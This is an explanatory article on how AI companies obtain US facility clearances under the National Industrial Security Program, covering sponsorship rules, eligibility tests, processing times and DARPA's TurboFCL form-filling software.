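# Facility clearance sponsorship for AI companies under the US National Industrial Security Program

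## What is a facility clearance?

A facility clearance is the US government's determination that a company is eligible for access to classified information. It applies to the company as a legal entity and is separate from the clearances that individual people hold. Hiring an engineer with a Top Secret clearance, for example, does not make an uncleared start-up eligible. The government grants facility clearances through the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), its system for protecting classified information held by private companies, universities and other outside organizations.

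The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the program's rulebook, defines a facility clearance (FCL) as an administrative determination that an "entity" is eligible for access to classified information. Despite the word "facility", the determination is not mainly about a building. The entity may be a whole corporation, a subsidiary, a branch office or one site. The determination covers a stated level of classification and every level below it, and it can be broad or limited to one contract or one agency. "Access" means the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information, so someone who could open a classified file has access even if they never open it. A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance; a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it.

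### What makes information classified

Information is not classified just because it is sensitive or dangerous. President Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, set four conditions, and information must meet all of them:

- An official with the authority to classify makes the decision.
- The information belongs to the government, comes from work done by or for it, or is under its control.
- It falls into one of eight subject categories, which include military plans, intelligence sources and methods, cryptology, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
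- The official judges that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably damage national security, and is able to identify or describe the damage.

The first decision to classify information can be made by the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials to whom they delegate that authority in writing. If a contractor's employee writes something that seems to need classification, the employee must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

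The second condition matters most for an AI company. Work the company funds itself for commercial customers does not become classified just because a foreign government would like to steal it. Nuclear weapons are the major exception. The Atomic Energy Act has a separate category, Restricted Data, that covers all data on the design and manufacture of atomic weapons, and the regulation's definition includes no requirement about who produced the data.

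The three levels differ only in how much harm to national security an official expects from disclosure: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. An official who has significant doubt about which of two levels applies must choose the lower one, and an official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information at all must leave it unclassified. Obama's order still governed classification in August 2025, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), and the NISPOM still cited it in July 2026.

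Two other labels are common in defense work and are separate from the three classification levels. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is classified intelligence about sources, methods or analysis, for which the Director of National Intelligence requires extra access controls. Controlled unclassified information is unclassified government information that needs careful handling. A company can work with a great deal of it without taking part in the NISP.

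### From separate agency rules to one program

Private firms build most of what the government's classified information describes, so secrets end up in their factories. Michael Thomas, director of the Information Security Oversight Office (the part of the National Archives that oversees classification across the government), gave an example in his opening remarks in the office's *Transcript for the NISPPAC Public Meeting on March 18, 2026* (2026). In the 1940s Emerson Radio, a maker of household radios, had a contract to manufacture the proximity fuse, which sets off a warhead near its target without a direct hit. Julius Rosenberg, then an inspector for the Army's Signal Corps, stole the design and passed it to the Soviet Union. Thomas traces the missile that brought down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960 to that theft.

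President Eisenhower issued *Executive Order 10865* in 1960, ten weeks before the U-2 went down. Its two aims, which are in tension, were to stop unauthorized disclosures of classified defense information and to protect individuals from "unreasonable or unwarranted encroachment" by the government. It directed the heads of five bodies, including the Departments of State and Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, to write rules for the classified information that each released to industry. The rules were to be as uniform as possible.

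By 1990 industrial security requirements were no longer uniform, and an estimated 21 agencies were imposing their own, according to the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the notice that introduced the present regulation. A firm with contracts from two agencies might need two different types of safe for material at the same classification level, and the government paid for the duplication through higher prices. In April 1990 President George H. W. Bush asked the National Security Council to look into a single program, and on January 6, 1993 he created one with Executive Order 12829. The Federal Register lists that order as an amendment to Eisenhower's, and the NISPOM is still based on both orders.

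Under Bush's order, the National Security Council gives overall policy direction, the Information Security Oversight Office monitors the program and issues directives to agencies, and the Secretary of Defense runs it day to day and issues the operating manual. Contractors have to give classified information protection equivalent to what it would get inside the executive branch.

For most of its existence, the NISPOM was a Defense Department manual. The department published it as a regulation in December 2020, effective February 24, 2021, and gave contractors six months to implement it. The new version added a requirement that cleared employees report foreign travel and contacts. A company still agrees to these rules voluntarily, but one that declines gets no classified information.

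### Who runs it, and how many facilities are cleared

Five agencies act as cognizant security agencies, meaning that each runs the program for its own contractors. They are:

- the Department of Defense (which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025)
- the Department of Energy
- the Nuclear Regulatory Commission
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which took on the role after a 2004 intelligence reform law
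- the Department of Homeland Security, which President Obama added in 2015

Agencies divide responsibility mostly by the type of classified information. For example, the Department of Energy controls access to nuclear weapons data, and the Director of National Intelligence controls access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI). The Department of Homeland Security runs a program for sharing classified information with companies that operate critical infrastructure, but a favorable finding under that program does not count as a facility clearance.

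In practice, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does nearly all of this work. It decides whether companies are eligible, inspects them afterwards and authorizes the computer systems on which they process classified information. It does this for the Department of Defense and, by agreement, for 35 other agencies, including Homeland Security and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, cites DCSA's own estimate that its work covers 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts. The Department of Defense created DCSA in 2019 by merging its industrial security service with two organizations that vet individuals. The same agency now handles most company clearances and most employee clearances, which probably makes the two easier to confuse. The company side is much smaller. In fiscal year 2025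 it had 479 staff and spent about $163 million, while vetting people has cost DCSA $1.2 billion or more a year.

DCSA's most recent public count is more than 12,500 cleared facilities, from a November 2024 agency overview that GAO cites. The total was about 12,500 when the regulation came out in 2020 and 12,519 in fiscal year 2023, so it has hardly changed. Headquarters, subsidiaries, divisions and branch offices each count as separate facilities, so the number of cleared companies must be lower, perhaps much lower.

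Many cleared facilities hold no classified information, so a facility clearance is poor evidence that a company is equipped to store it. Staff of these "non-possessing" facilities see classified information only at government sites or other contractors' premises. GAO's figures for them differ. It says a DCSA center oversees about 5,000, or 40 percent of the program's facilities, but elsewhere puts the total at about 8,000, which would be closer to two-thirds. The higher figure looks more plausible as a total because the center was set up to take on only some of them.

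### Five approvals that people confuse

News about AI companies and the military tends to use words like "cleared" and "approved" for several different kinds of approval. There are at least five kinds, and different officials grant them.

| Approval | Question it answers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | Is this company eligible for access to classified information? | A cognizant security agency, usually through DCSA |
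| Personnel clearance | Is this person eligible? | Government adjudicators, for most contractors at DCSA |
| Storage approval | May the company keep classified material at this site? | The same agency that oversees the company's clearance |
| Secure-room accreditation | Is this room fit for SCI? | The responsible intelligence agency |
| Software authorization | Is this service secure enough for data of this sensitivity? | Federal agencies under FedRAMP; for military use, the Defense Information Systems Agency |

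FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the government's common security review for cloud services that hold unclassified federal data. The Department of Defense adds its own impact levels. Level 2 covers public information, levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, and level 6 covers information classified up to Secret.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot and sells it to the Army. At first, soldiers use it through a browser to draft maintenance schedules and personnel forms. Some of this material is sensitive but none of it is classified, so the service needs FedRAMP approval, plus impact level 4 or 5, but the company doesn't need a facility clearance. It could not get one based on this work, because none of its staff need classified information. This would still be true if the contract called for background checks or let engineers into a guarded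 building. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Facility Clearance (FCL) Orientation Handbook* (2020), which predates the regulation, warns new companies that neither of those is the same as a requirement for classified access.

The term "sponsor" can be confusing because a cloud service seeking FedRAMP authorization has traditionally needed an agency "sponsor" too. In 2025, a member of the public asked the NISP's advisory committee a question about FedRAMP: who would sponsor a software firm that had no direct dealings with the government? An agency's support for a FedRAMP application does not start the facility clearance process.

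Now the Army wants the chatbot on its Secret network. The company hands a copy of the model to a cloud provider that already holds a facility clearance, and the provider's cleared staff install it in a classified data center and run it there. Officials review the whole system and authorize it at impact level 6. Soldiers type Secret questions and get Secret answers, but nothing flows back to the developer, whose staff have had neither the ability nor the opportunity to learn anything classified. In the regulation's terms they have had no access. Approval of a model for a classified network therefore does not show that its developer holds a facility clearance. This is an inference from the definitions, since the regulation has no passage about AI models, but I can't see a way around it. (The approval doesn't show that the developer lacks a clearance, either.)

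If the Army asks an AI company's engineers to read Secret logs to find out why the company's chatbot is giving bad answers, the agreement between them becomes a classified contract, even if every page of the contract is unclassified. The company then needs a facility clearance at the Secret level. Each engineer needs a personnel clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know what is in those logs.

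The company could also reach this point without anyone intending to show it classified information. The Code of Federal Regulations extends the rules to work that requires no knowledge of classified information, if reasonable physical measures cannot stop the workers from seeing or hearing it. A technician who repairs servers in a room where screens display classified information could be in that position. An engineer with administrator rights over the classified system probably has access too, on the plain meaning of "ability and opportunity". For a real deployment, the main question is therefore who can see the prompts and outputs.

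If the engineers read the logs at an Army base, the company can remain a non-possessing facility. If they want to work from their own office, the company needs approval to store classified material there, because the regulation explicitly excludes storage authority from a finding of eligibility. Since January 2026, contractors have been able to approve some of their own storage areas if they follow DCSA's procedures. The company also needs authorization for the computers that will process the logs, which is separate from FedRAMP. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) report that DCSA was taking an average of 64 days to authorize a system and oversaw about 4,550 such systems.

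Last, suppose the logs contain intelligence from a human source and the material is SCI. A Secret facility clearance and an ordinary locked room are no longer enough. The engineers need separate approval for SCI, and the work must be done in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room built and accredited for the purpose. An industry representative at the March 2026 meeting complained that "facility accreditation" was taking 12 to 18 months. He was reporting for the committee's physical security group, so the figure almost certainly describes the wait for secure rooms, not for facility clearances.

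## Who can sponsor a company, and when?

Under 32 CFR 117.9, a company needs a sponsor and a piece of work that requires access to classified information before DCSA will consider it for a facility clearance. Paragraph (a)(10) says that a company cannot apply for itself. Its sponsor must be either a government contracting activity (GCA), the part of an agency that awards and manages contracts, or a contractor that is already cleared. Either can sponsor the company at any point in the life of a contract or agreement "at which the entity must have access to classified information to participate", expressly including the period when companies are still competing for the work.

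Under paragraph (c)(1), a company must need access "in connection with a legitimate USG [US government] or foreign government requirement," and the cognizant security agency must judge that access to be consistent with US national security interests. Hoping to do classified work someday does not meet this test, nor does owning technology that the government wants protected. A company must continue to meet the test to keep its clearance.

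A foreign government or a NATO body can start the clearance process for a US company if a security agreement provides for it. This rule appears in the Department of the Air Force's *National Industrial Security Program* (2026), the current Air Force edition of the Defense Department's manual for agencies that sponsor companies. Under the same manual, a US agency can also ask for a limited clearance, which covers one narrowly defined contract and only that agency's information. A contractor cannot sponsor a company for a limited clearance, because the agency has to explain the compelling need and formally accept the risk.

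### Which agreements count

The regulation's term "classified contract" covers any contract, license, agreement or grant that a company cannot perform without access to classified information, as well as the bids, proposals and negotiations that precede it. Section 117.2(a)(4) also names cooperative research and development agreements, in which a federal laboratory and an outside partner pool staff, equipment or intellectual property for a research project, and the laboratory may contribute anything except money.

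An AI developer could therefore qualify for sponsorship without selling anything. For example, its researchers might work unpaid with a military laboratory to test how well a model analyzes Secret sensor data. If they need to see the data, the laboratory's contracting office can sponsor the developer and attach the research agreement as justification. But if the laboratory's own staff run the tests and share only an unclassified score, the developer doesn't need access, so the laboratory has no grounds to sponsor it.

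### What a sponsor has to submit

The usual evidence of need is DD Form 254, the Contract Security Classification Specification. An agency fills one in for each classified contract to tell the contractor which information is classified and how to protect it. Under the Department of the Air Force manual, the form and its attachments are the only authorized way to give a contractor that guidance. The agency sends any classified parts of the guidance separately. DCSA will also consider other documents, including a statement of work, a request for proposals, a broad agency announcement (an open call for research ideas) or a cooperative research agreement.

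The sponsor files its request in DCSA's online system. The request identifies the company and the person who will be its facility security officer, the employee in charge of compliance. It also states the clearance level, any need to store classified material at the company, and the tasks that require access. A sponsoring agency should also pass on anything it knows that might count against the company, such as a ban on government contracts. DCSA suggested in *Submitting a Sponsorship Request* (2020) that sponsors tell the government official responsible for the contract to expect a call, because DCSA may reject a request if it cannot reach that person in time.

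The rest of the evidence depends on whether the agency has awarded the contract. After award, the sponsor has to show that the company needs access to do the work, usually with a signed DD Form 254 and a statement of work. Before award, it has to show that the company needs access to prepare its bid, even if the work itself will be classified. It then supplies the solicitation number, the opening and closing dates, a DD Form 254 for the bidding stage and the agency's written approval for early access. *Facility Clearance Process* (Wagner, 2019), a DCSA briefing for industry, lists solicitations with no classified access before award among the main reasons for rejecting requests. The briefing predates the current regulation, but paragraph (a)(10) keeps the same condition.

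According to DCSA's *The Facility Clearance Process* (2024), the agency receives nearly 2,300 sponsorship requests a year, rejects 50 percent of them and grants about 1,200 new clearances. The number of accepted requests is therefore close to the number of new clearances, which suggests that most companies whose requests are accepted are eventually cleared. The comparison is rough, since a clearance may come a year after the request and a rejected sponsor can try again.

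Many requests are rejected because of paperwork problems, such as a missing agency authorization or forms that contradict each other. Others are rejected because the company doesn't need a facility clearance. Wagner's example was a services contract or IT job that requires people with clearances but where they never receive classified information.

DCSA has tried to reduce rejections. Its *Updated Sponsorship and Facility Clearance Package Submission Procedures* (2023) gave a rejection rate of 53 percent and a target of about 15 percent. Since March 2023, DCSA has returned incomplete requests with a list of corrections and a deadline. If the sponsor resubmits a request with the same gaps, DCSA rejects it and the sponsor has to start again. The rejection rate was still 50 percent in the February 2024 briefing. The company can do little about a returned or rejected request because it is not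 the applicant. DCSA tells the company about a rejection but refers it to the sponsor for the details.

### Prime contractors and joint ventures

A prime contractor is a company that contracts directly with the government. If it has a clearance, it can sponsor an uncleared subcontractor that needs classified access. The prime writes the subcontract's DD Form 254 and can usually sign it without asking the agency. For some categories, including SCI, nuclear weapon design information and NATO information, the agency must authorize the subcontract in writing. The prime's clearance must be at least as high as the subcontractor's. The prime can't clear the subcontractor's engineers individually instead, because the regulation bars contractors from requesting personnel clearances for a subcontractor's employees.

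A company cannot avoid the sponsorship requirement by forming a joint venture with a cleared firm. To hold its own clearance, a joint venture must be a legal entity, such as a limited liability company, and must appoint its own security officials. It must also have won a classified contract or found a sponsor for one it has bid on. Under section 1629 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, a joint venture needs no clearance of its own if every partner that will do classified work already holds one at the right level. The agency still submits a sponsorship request for the venture, and DCSA decides whether the exemption applies.

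This exemption would not help an uncleared AI developer that planned to do part of the classified work, because the developer's own lack of a clearance would disqualify the venture. An uncleared developer doing only unclassified work could join, but the other partners would have to formally exclude it from classified information.

### Three cases

Suppose a defense contractor with a Secret facility clearance builds military systems out of other firms' products. This "integrator" licenses a model from an uncleared AI developer and runs it on its own classified computers. As with the Army chatbot on the Secret network, the developer sees nothing classified, so only the integrator needs a clearance. Under section 117.17, an agreement that requires no access to classified information is not a classified contract, so neither the integrator nor the agency can sponsor the developer on the basis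 of this license.

The answer changes if the agency signs with the developer instead, and the developer hires the integrator to do all the classified work. The developer is then the prime contractor, and section 117.9(a)(5) requires a prime to hold a clearance at least as high as its subcontractor's, even when only the subcontractor will have access. The agency would therefore have to sponsor the developer, although the engineering is identical in the two deals and the developer's staff see no classified information in either. Whether an AI developer needs a clearance depends on who holds the contract with the agency, as well as who can see the data.

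If the model under the original license starts giving wrong answers that the integrator cannot explain, the developer's engineers have to examine it inside the classified system. They and their company then need clearances, as they would to read the Army's Secret logs. The integrator can sponsor the developer under a classified subcontract, or the agency can sponsor it directly. The parties can sign the agreement at once, but section 117.9(a)(4) bars the engineers from access until the company itself is eligible.

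If the integrator's staff can reproduce the fault with unclassified prompts, the engineers may not need access, because they can fix a copy of the model at their own office. A sponsor would have a stronger case if it explained why that would not work.

In the last case, the agency asks for proposals for a new AI system. The main document is unclassified, but an annex on the threats the system must detect is Secret, and nobody can write a serious bid without reading it. The developer therefore needs a clearance to compete. The agency can sponsor it, and so can a cleared prime contractor if the developer is bidding for part of that contractor's work. The developer can name the employees who will prepare the bid, and they can go through personnel vetting while the company is being cleared. Under the Department of the Air Force manual, the agency must check that every bidder has a clearance and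 approved storage at the level of the annex before releasing the annex.

Time is the likely problem, because bidding could close before the developer is allowed to open the annex unless the agency plans for the delay. In Wagner's outline of the process, DCSA's first review of a company's documents ran to day 45, and there was no set date for a decision. DCSA can, however, continue processing a company that has missed the deadline if the company did not cause the delay and is likely to enter classified negotiations within 12 months. A would-be subcontractor must also have a reasonable chance of winning a classified subcontract.

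### Is the rule circular?

An agency can award a classified contract to an uncleared company and withhold the classified information until the company is cleared. Companies new to defense work often complain that they need a clearance to win classified work and classified work to get a clearance, but this is wrong as a description of the law. Under the Department of the Air Force manual, an agency cannot exclude a company from a competition just because it has no clearance, provided that the company is eligible and willing to go through the clearance process promptly. Prospective subcontractors can also bid without a clearance if bidding requires no classified access.

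The complaint is fairer as a description of practice. The best evidence is the *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025), which MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, produced under a government contract. Six interviewees suggested that agencies were unprepared to sponsor companies, saying that contracting officers were too busy, had no experience of sponsorship or preferred to leave it to prime contractors. Companies of all sizes reported that agencies rarely supplied a DD Form 254 before award. One interviewee's company wrote the form for the agency, and it still went through four to six versions over weeks or months.

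Prime contractors can also sponsor companies, and some interviewees found them quicker because they know DCSA's process better. But smaller companies told MITRE that primes have an incentive to choose subcontractors that already hold clearances. They also said that subcontracting meant lower margins and could expose their intellectual property to the prime. Among questionnaire respondents, 60 percent of academic institutions but only 30 percent of small and medium-sized businesses wanted the government as their main or only sponsor. Fewer companies may therefore dislike prime sponsorship than the interviews suggest.

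The MITRE study is better evidence of how sponsorship goes wrong than of how often it does. MITRE describes its findings as based on 6,734 companies, but it collected data from 105 organizations. The larger number includes the companies that 35 industry groups and security-service firms represent. Only five of the 105 were "nontraditional" defense contractors, the category closest to an AI developer entering the field. A count of how often uncleared bidders win classified contracts would help show how common sponsorship problems are, but interviews can't provide that count.

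The government's main reason for the rule is that clearing every hopeful company would waste effort. If ten uncleared companies bid for one contract, nine of the clearances would serve no purpose. The Department of the Air Force manual therefore encourages agencies to keep classified information out of the bidding stage where they can, so that only the winner has to go through the process. The government pays for the processing, and each clearance also adds to DCSA's inspection work. DCSA generally aims to review each of the more than 12,500 cleared facilities every 12 or 18 months, which would take about 8,300 reviews a year even at the longer interval. GAO reports just over 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025. Another reason for the rule is that each additional company with access is another place from which information can leak. The regulation also limits clearances for individuals.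 Contractors must keep requests to the minimum and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees".

These are good reasons not to clear whole lists of bidders, but they leave only a small role for sponsorship at the bid stage. When an agency keeps classified information out of a solicitation, uncleared companies can bid more easily, but nobody can sponsor them until one of them wins. The winner then has to wait for its clearance, while a cleared competitor could have started right away. An agency in a hurry therefore has a reason to prefer the cleared competitor, whatever the manual requires.

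MITRE recommends that agencies issue a DD Form 254 with every classified solicitation, so that companies can find sponsors earlier. The manual already requires this, so part of the problem is that agencies are not following their own rules. MITRE also quotes the sponsorship rule as allowing sponsorship "at any point during the contracting or agreement lifecycle" but omits the condition that follows, that the company must need access at that point to participate. Attaching a DD Form 254 to an otherwise unclassified solicitation would help bidders by telling them what security the job will involve, but it would not give them a need for access before award. For the proposal to work as intended, the Defense Department would have to change that condition or DCSA would have to interpret it more loosely.

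Bid-stage sponsorship therefore addresses only a small part of the complaint, because it helps only companies that know about a solicitation with classified content, have found a willing sponsor and have enough time. A few programs try to sponsor companies that aren't pursuing a particular contract, ahead of any classified work.

Leading AI developers are probably better placed to find a sponsor than the small firms in the study, because an agency that wants a particular model has a reason to sponsor the company that makes it. Their larger obstacle may be that they often don't need access to classified information, because a cleared integrator can run the model without their help.

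## What happens between sponsorship and a decision?

After DCSA accepts a sponsorship request, the company has 20 days to submit its corporate records and 45 days to submit its leaders for background investigations. Both periods are counted in calendar days from the day DCSA sends the company a "Welcome Email". Jones quotes these deadlines from DCSA's current web page in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a July 2026 article on a recruitment site for cleared workers. Older DCSA guidance allowed another 14 days for fingerprints, which are now also due by day 45. DCSA has no published deadline for its own decision.

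The process runs roughly in this order:

1. DCSA accepts the sponsor's request and sends the Welcome Email (day 1).
2. The company uploads its governance documents and signed forms (by day 20).
3. A DCSA industrial security representative reviews them and settles which leaders need clearances.
4. Those leaders submit questionnaires and fingerprints (by day 45).
5. The representative holds an orientation meeting with the company.
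6. DCSA may grant an interim clearance while the investigations continue.
7. DCSA grants a final clearance once all the leaders who need clearances have them.

This outline comes mainly from the March 2020 orientation handbook of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). DCSA was still drafting a replacement in March 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office.

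### What the company sends in

Most of the package is about who controls the company. A privately held corporation sends its articles of incorporation, bylaws, stock ledger and recent board minutes. A public company sends its latest securities filings instead of the ledger, and a limited liability company sends its operating agreement. If another company owns the applicant, DCSA also asks for a chart of every company above it, with the percentage each one owns.

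DCSA (2024) asks parent companies for their own governance documents, ownership records and a list of key managers with their citizenship. It also asks for a resolution excluding the parent from classified information, where that applies, and a single foreign-interest form covering the whole group.

The applicant first needs a CAGE code, the government's identifier for suppliers. Jones notes DCSA's warning that applying without one can cause "significant delays or discontinuation". The applicant then signs DD Form 441, a security agreement with the government that commits it to following the NISPOM. It also completes Standard Form 328, on foreign interests, and a list of its key management personnel.

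The company only partly controls whether it meets the day-45 deadline, because on a first clearance DCSA has to approve the documents and open the investigation forms before the leaders can fill out the forms. Jones suggests calling DCSA if the forms have not arrived by about day 30.

The orientation meeting also serves to check the company. As the handbook describes it, the representative visits the company, reviews its plans for security and for detecting insider threats, and inspects proof that its leaders are US citizens, such as a current or expired passport.

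DCSA returns incomplete packages, just as it returns incomplete sponsorship requests. If the company resubmits a package with the same gaps, DCSA discontinues the package, but the sponsorship remains in place.

### The other eligibility tests

Section 117.9(c) of the regulation, as it appears on the eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules, sets nine conditions. Two of them are the need for access and the absence of disqualifying foreign influence, which DCSA reviews separately. Under the remaining seven, the company must:

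- exist under the laws of the United States, a state, the District of Columbia, an organized US territory or a federally acknowledged tribe
- be located in the United States or its territories
- have a record of integrity and lawful conduct in business
- have three named officials who hold clearances and are not barred from government contracts
- keep enough cleared employees to run its security program
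- pose no unacceptable risk to national security, in the agency's judgment
- meet any other requirement for classified access that the agency or the law imposes

A US-based AI developer incorporated in Delaware would easily pass the tests of law and location. The tests of integrity and unacceptable risk are harder to predict because the paragraph sets no threshold for either, and it gives no guidance on how DCSA should treat, for example, a regulator's fine or a large civil settlement. The requirement for three cleared officials is much more definite, and a company can fail it if its founder must be one of the three and cannot get a clearance.

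### Which leaders need clearances

The three officials are the senior management official, the facility security officer and the insider threat program senior official. The senior management official is the employee with ultimate authority over the facility's operations, usually the chief executive or president. The insider threat official runs the company's program for spotting employees who might leak or steal classified information. DCSA (2026) requires this person to have authority over the program and a clearance at the same level as the facility's. One person can hold more than one post.

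"Key management personnel" is a wider group. It includes anyone with a majority stake and anyone with direct or indirect authority to influence the company's management or its classified work. Jones gives the example of a silent investor with a veto on the board. People in this group do not automatically need a clearance, but DCSA, not the company, decides who does. If DCSA agrees that someone can stay uncleared, the company's board passes a resolution, in wording the regulation prescribes, formally excluding that person from classified information.

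| Person | Needs a clearance? | Can the company exclude them? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior management official | Yes | Only temporarily, after a change such as a new appointment |
| Facility security officer | Yes | No |
| Insider threat official | Yes | No |
| Board chair | Yes, in DCSA's 2020 handbook | Only if DCSA agrees |
| Other directors and officers | If their duties require access, or DCSA requires it | If DCSA agrees |
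| Controlling investor | DCSA decides | If DCSA agrees |

The chair of a corporation may not always need a clearance. The handbook lists the chair among the people who do, but section 117.9(c) names only the three officials. DCSA can choose to add others, so it could legally excuse a chair, though a company should not count on it.

Suppose an AI start-up's founder, a Canadian citizen, is its chief executive and senior management official. Only US citizens can hold a personnel clearance, so DCSA cannot clear the company while a non-citizen is its senior management official. Temporary exclusion would not help, because it applies only when a change at the company puts a new person in the post, and only while that person's clearance is in progress. A founder who has become a US citizen meets the citizenship requirement, although the investigation will still cover foreign ties.

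The start-up could name an American colleague as senior management official, but that person must have the authority the title implies. DCSA compares the list of key managers with the company's governance documents, and contradictions are a common reason for returning packages. If the bylaws give the founder final authority over every decision, giving the colleague the title won't solve the problem.

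A more promising option is to put the classified work in a subsidiary with its own American chief executive. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's guide, notes that some companies set up subsidiaries solely for US government business. DCSA processes the parent and subsidiary separately, and it can let the parent be excluded from classified access. But if DCSA decides the parent also needs a clearance, the founder's citizenship becomes an obstacle again. A foreign citizen's control of the parent also raises the question of foreign influence.

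Under this arrangement, an AI developer's engineers who need to see classified data would have to work for the subsidiary, because a contractor can request clearances only for its own employees and consultants. They could not discuss that data with uncleared colleagues at the parent, including the founder. This may be manageable for a team that maintains a finished model on a government network, but it would be much harder for a company whose researchers move constantly between projects.

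An American chief executive who does not want a clearance creates the same legal problem as the Canadian founder, but this one can be solved. Some executives may object to the questionnaire, which covers topics such as foreign contacts, finances and drug use. Others may not want to know secrets, but a senior official can hold a clearance without ever reading a classified document, because eligibility and access are separate.

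Directors who are reluctant to be cleared are easier to accommodate, since DCSA can allow the company to exclude them from access to classified information. If all of an AI company's outside directors are excluded, they can still vote on whether to accept military work in general, but they cannot examine the classified details of how the military uses the model. A board that wants to examine those details needs at least one cleared director with an accepted need to know.

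### Interim and final clearances

Investigators use one tier of background investigation for access up to Secret and another for Top Secret and SCI. If a leader already holds a valid clearance at the right level, the company doesn't have to wait for a new investigation of that person. A leader who has gone more than 24 months without a clearance has to complete the questionnaire again.

DCSA can grant an interim facility clearance at its sole discretion before the investigations are complete. The regulation sets no criteria, but the handbook requires that DCSA find no unresolved foreign influence, that the essential leaders hold at least interim personnel clearances, and that the orientation meeting has taken place. An interim clearance lets a company start classified work earlier, with limits on the information it can see. If a key manager loses an interim personnel clearance, the company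 must remove that person from the post and from access to classified information, or DCSA will withdraw the company's interim clearance.

For a final clearance, every essential leader must be cleared at the full level, and the company must have no unresolved "changed condition", such as a new owner, director or address, that affects the decision. This could be a nuisance for an AI developer that raises money often, because a funding round can change both the ownership chart and the board while DCSA is reviewing them. Interviewees told MITRE that DCSA's online system locks a company out while one change is pending, which causes long holds. MITRE recommends letting companies file several changes at once.

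A company that already has a final clearance from another cognizant security agency should be able to skip most of this process, since under the regulation agencies are not supposed to repeat each other's work. MITRE found one company that went through the whole Defense Department process unnecessarily. It already had a "favorable entity eligibility determination" from an intelligence agency but didn't know that this was the same thing as a facility clearance.

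### How long it takes

DCSA does not publish an average processing time. It tells companies on its website that it is "unable to provide a timeline due to many variables", and Jones found no average in the agency's budget documents or in GAO's work. The available figures measure volume, errors and the size of the queue.

DCSA issued 1,132 facility clearances in fiscal year 2025, according to Jones's reading of its budget request for fiscal 2027. Pending cases fell from 482 to 307 and then to 247. Dividing 247 by 1,132 gives about 0.22 years, or 11 weeks, which would be the average wait if cases arrived and left at a steady rate and "pending" covered the whole process. Jones dismisses this sort of conversion as "invented arithmetic", a fair objection because the queue was shrinking and the count may leave out packages that companies are correcting. Companies with foreign investors should expect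 a much longer wait, as MITRE puts the foreign-interest review and any resulting safeguards at 40 weeks or more.

The best-known figure on errors is second-hand. According to Jones, DCSA reported in its December 2025 newsletter that it returned 67 percent of roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year because something was missing or incomplete. That is at least consistent with a DCSA memo Jones cites for 2023, in which DCSA reported a 70 percent rejection rate for company packages and an average of 2.5 rounds of submission, against a target of 1.1. Jones warns against treating the fall from 70 to 67 percent as progress, because the newer figure combines types of package that the memo counted separately.

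Most returned packages probably succeed eventually. If DCSA returned 67 percent of 1,700 packages, only about 560 got through the first time, yet it issued 1,132 clearances that year. The two counts may not cover exactly the same cases, but the gap between them is large.

Jones reports that the newsletter lists three main causes of returns: ownership charts, answers on the foreign-interest form, and lists of key managers that don't match the governance documents. The most avoidable mistake is sending a chart of the company's staff when DCSA wants a chart of the companies that own it. Vague answers about foreign contracts cause the most trouble on the foreign-interest form.

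Companies interviewed by MITRE put more of the blame on DCSA. They described a "checklist mentality", requests for documents that seemed unnecessary, and regional offices that interpreted the same rule differently. DCSA acknowledged a list of regional inconsistencies at the advisory committee's March 2026 meeting. It said it wanted a consistent process but would still allow different outcomes where the risks differed. Both explanations are plausible, and DCSA's return rate does not distinguish between them.

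Personnel vetting also causes delays. At the same meeting, DCSA reported a backlog of 3,000 Top Secret-level cases and 9,000 Secret-level cases awaiting a decision. It had completed a backlog of investigations, and those cases then went to the officials who decide whether to grant clearances. These totals include people other than company leaders. However, the director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which reviews proposed denials, told the committee that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favorably.

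The process can also slow down for reasons unrelated to the company. During the lapse in federal funding in autumn 2025, DCSA's *NISP Notification* (2025) announced that the agency would begin processing facility clearances for companies supporting "excepted" activities, meaning work that continues during a shutdown, but warned that its capacity was limited. For personnel clearances requested from November 3, an agency official had to list each person by name and confirm that the clearance was necessary for excepted work. A start-up whose first classified contract was not urgent would have had a weak case for getting its clearance processed.

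GAO's April 2026 review is relevant to delays mainly for what it reports about DCSA's software. According to Jones's summary, DCSA has been building a replacement for its online system since April 2024, but the part that handles facility clearances is not due until fiscal year 2028.

### TurboFCL

TurboFCL is software that helps companies prepare their facility clearance packages. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Defense Department's research agency, commissioned it after sponsoring small companies for clearances itself. According to DARPA's Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) page for the project, companies misunderstood the forms, filled them in incorrectly and lost track of deadlines. DARPA's security staff had to answer their questions, and DCSA rejected some packages.

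DARPA asked for a program modeled on TurboTax, the consumer tax software, that would use language models to prompt the user for information, complete the forms, explain the deadlines and answer basic questions. The company would still have to supply accurate answers. DARPA offered free access through December 2026 to companies willing to test the software, and ClearanceJobs reports that it later opened the test to any organization pursuing a facility clearance. DARPA plans to release a commercial version afterwards.

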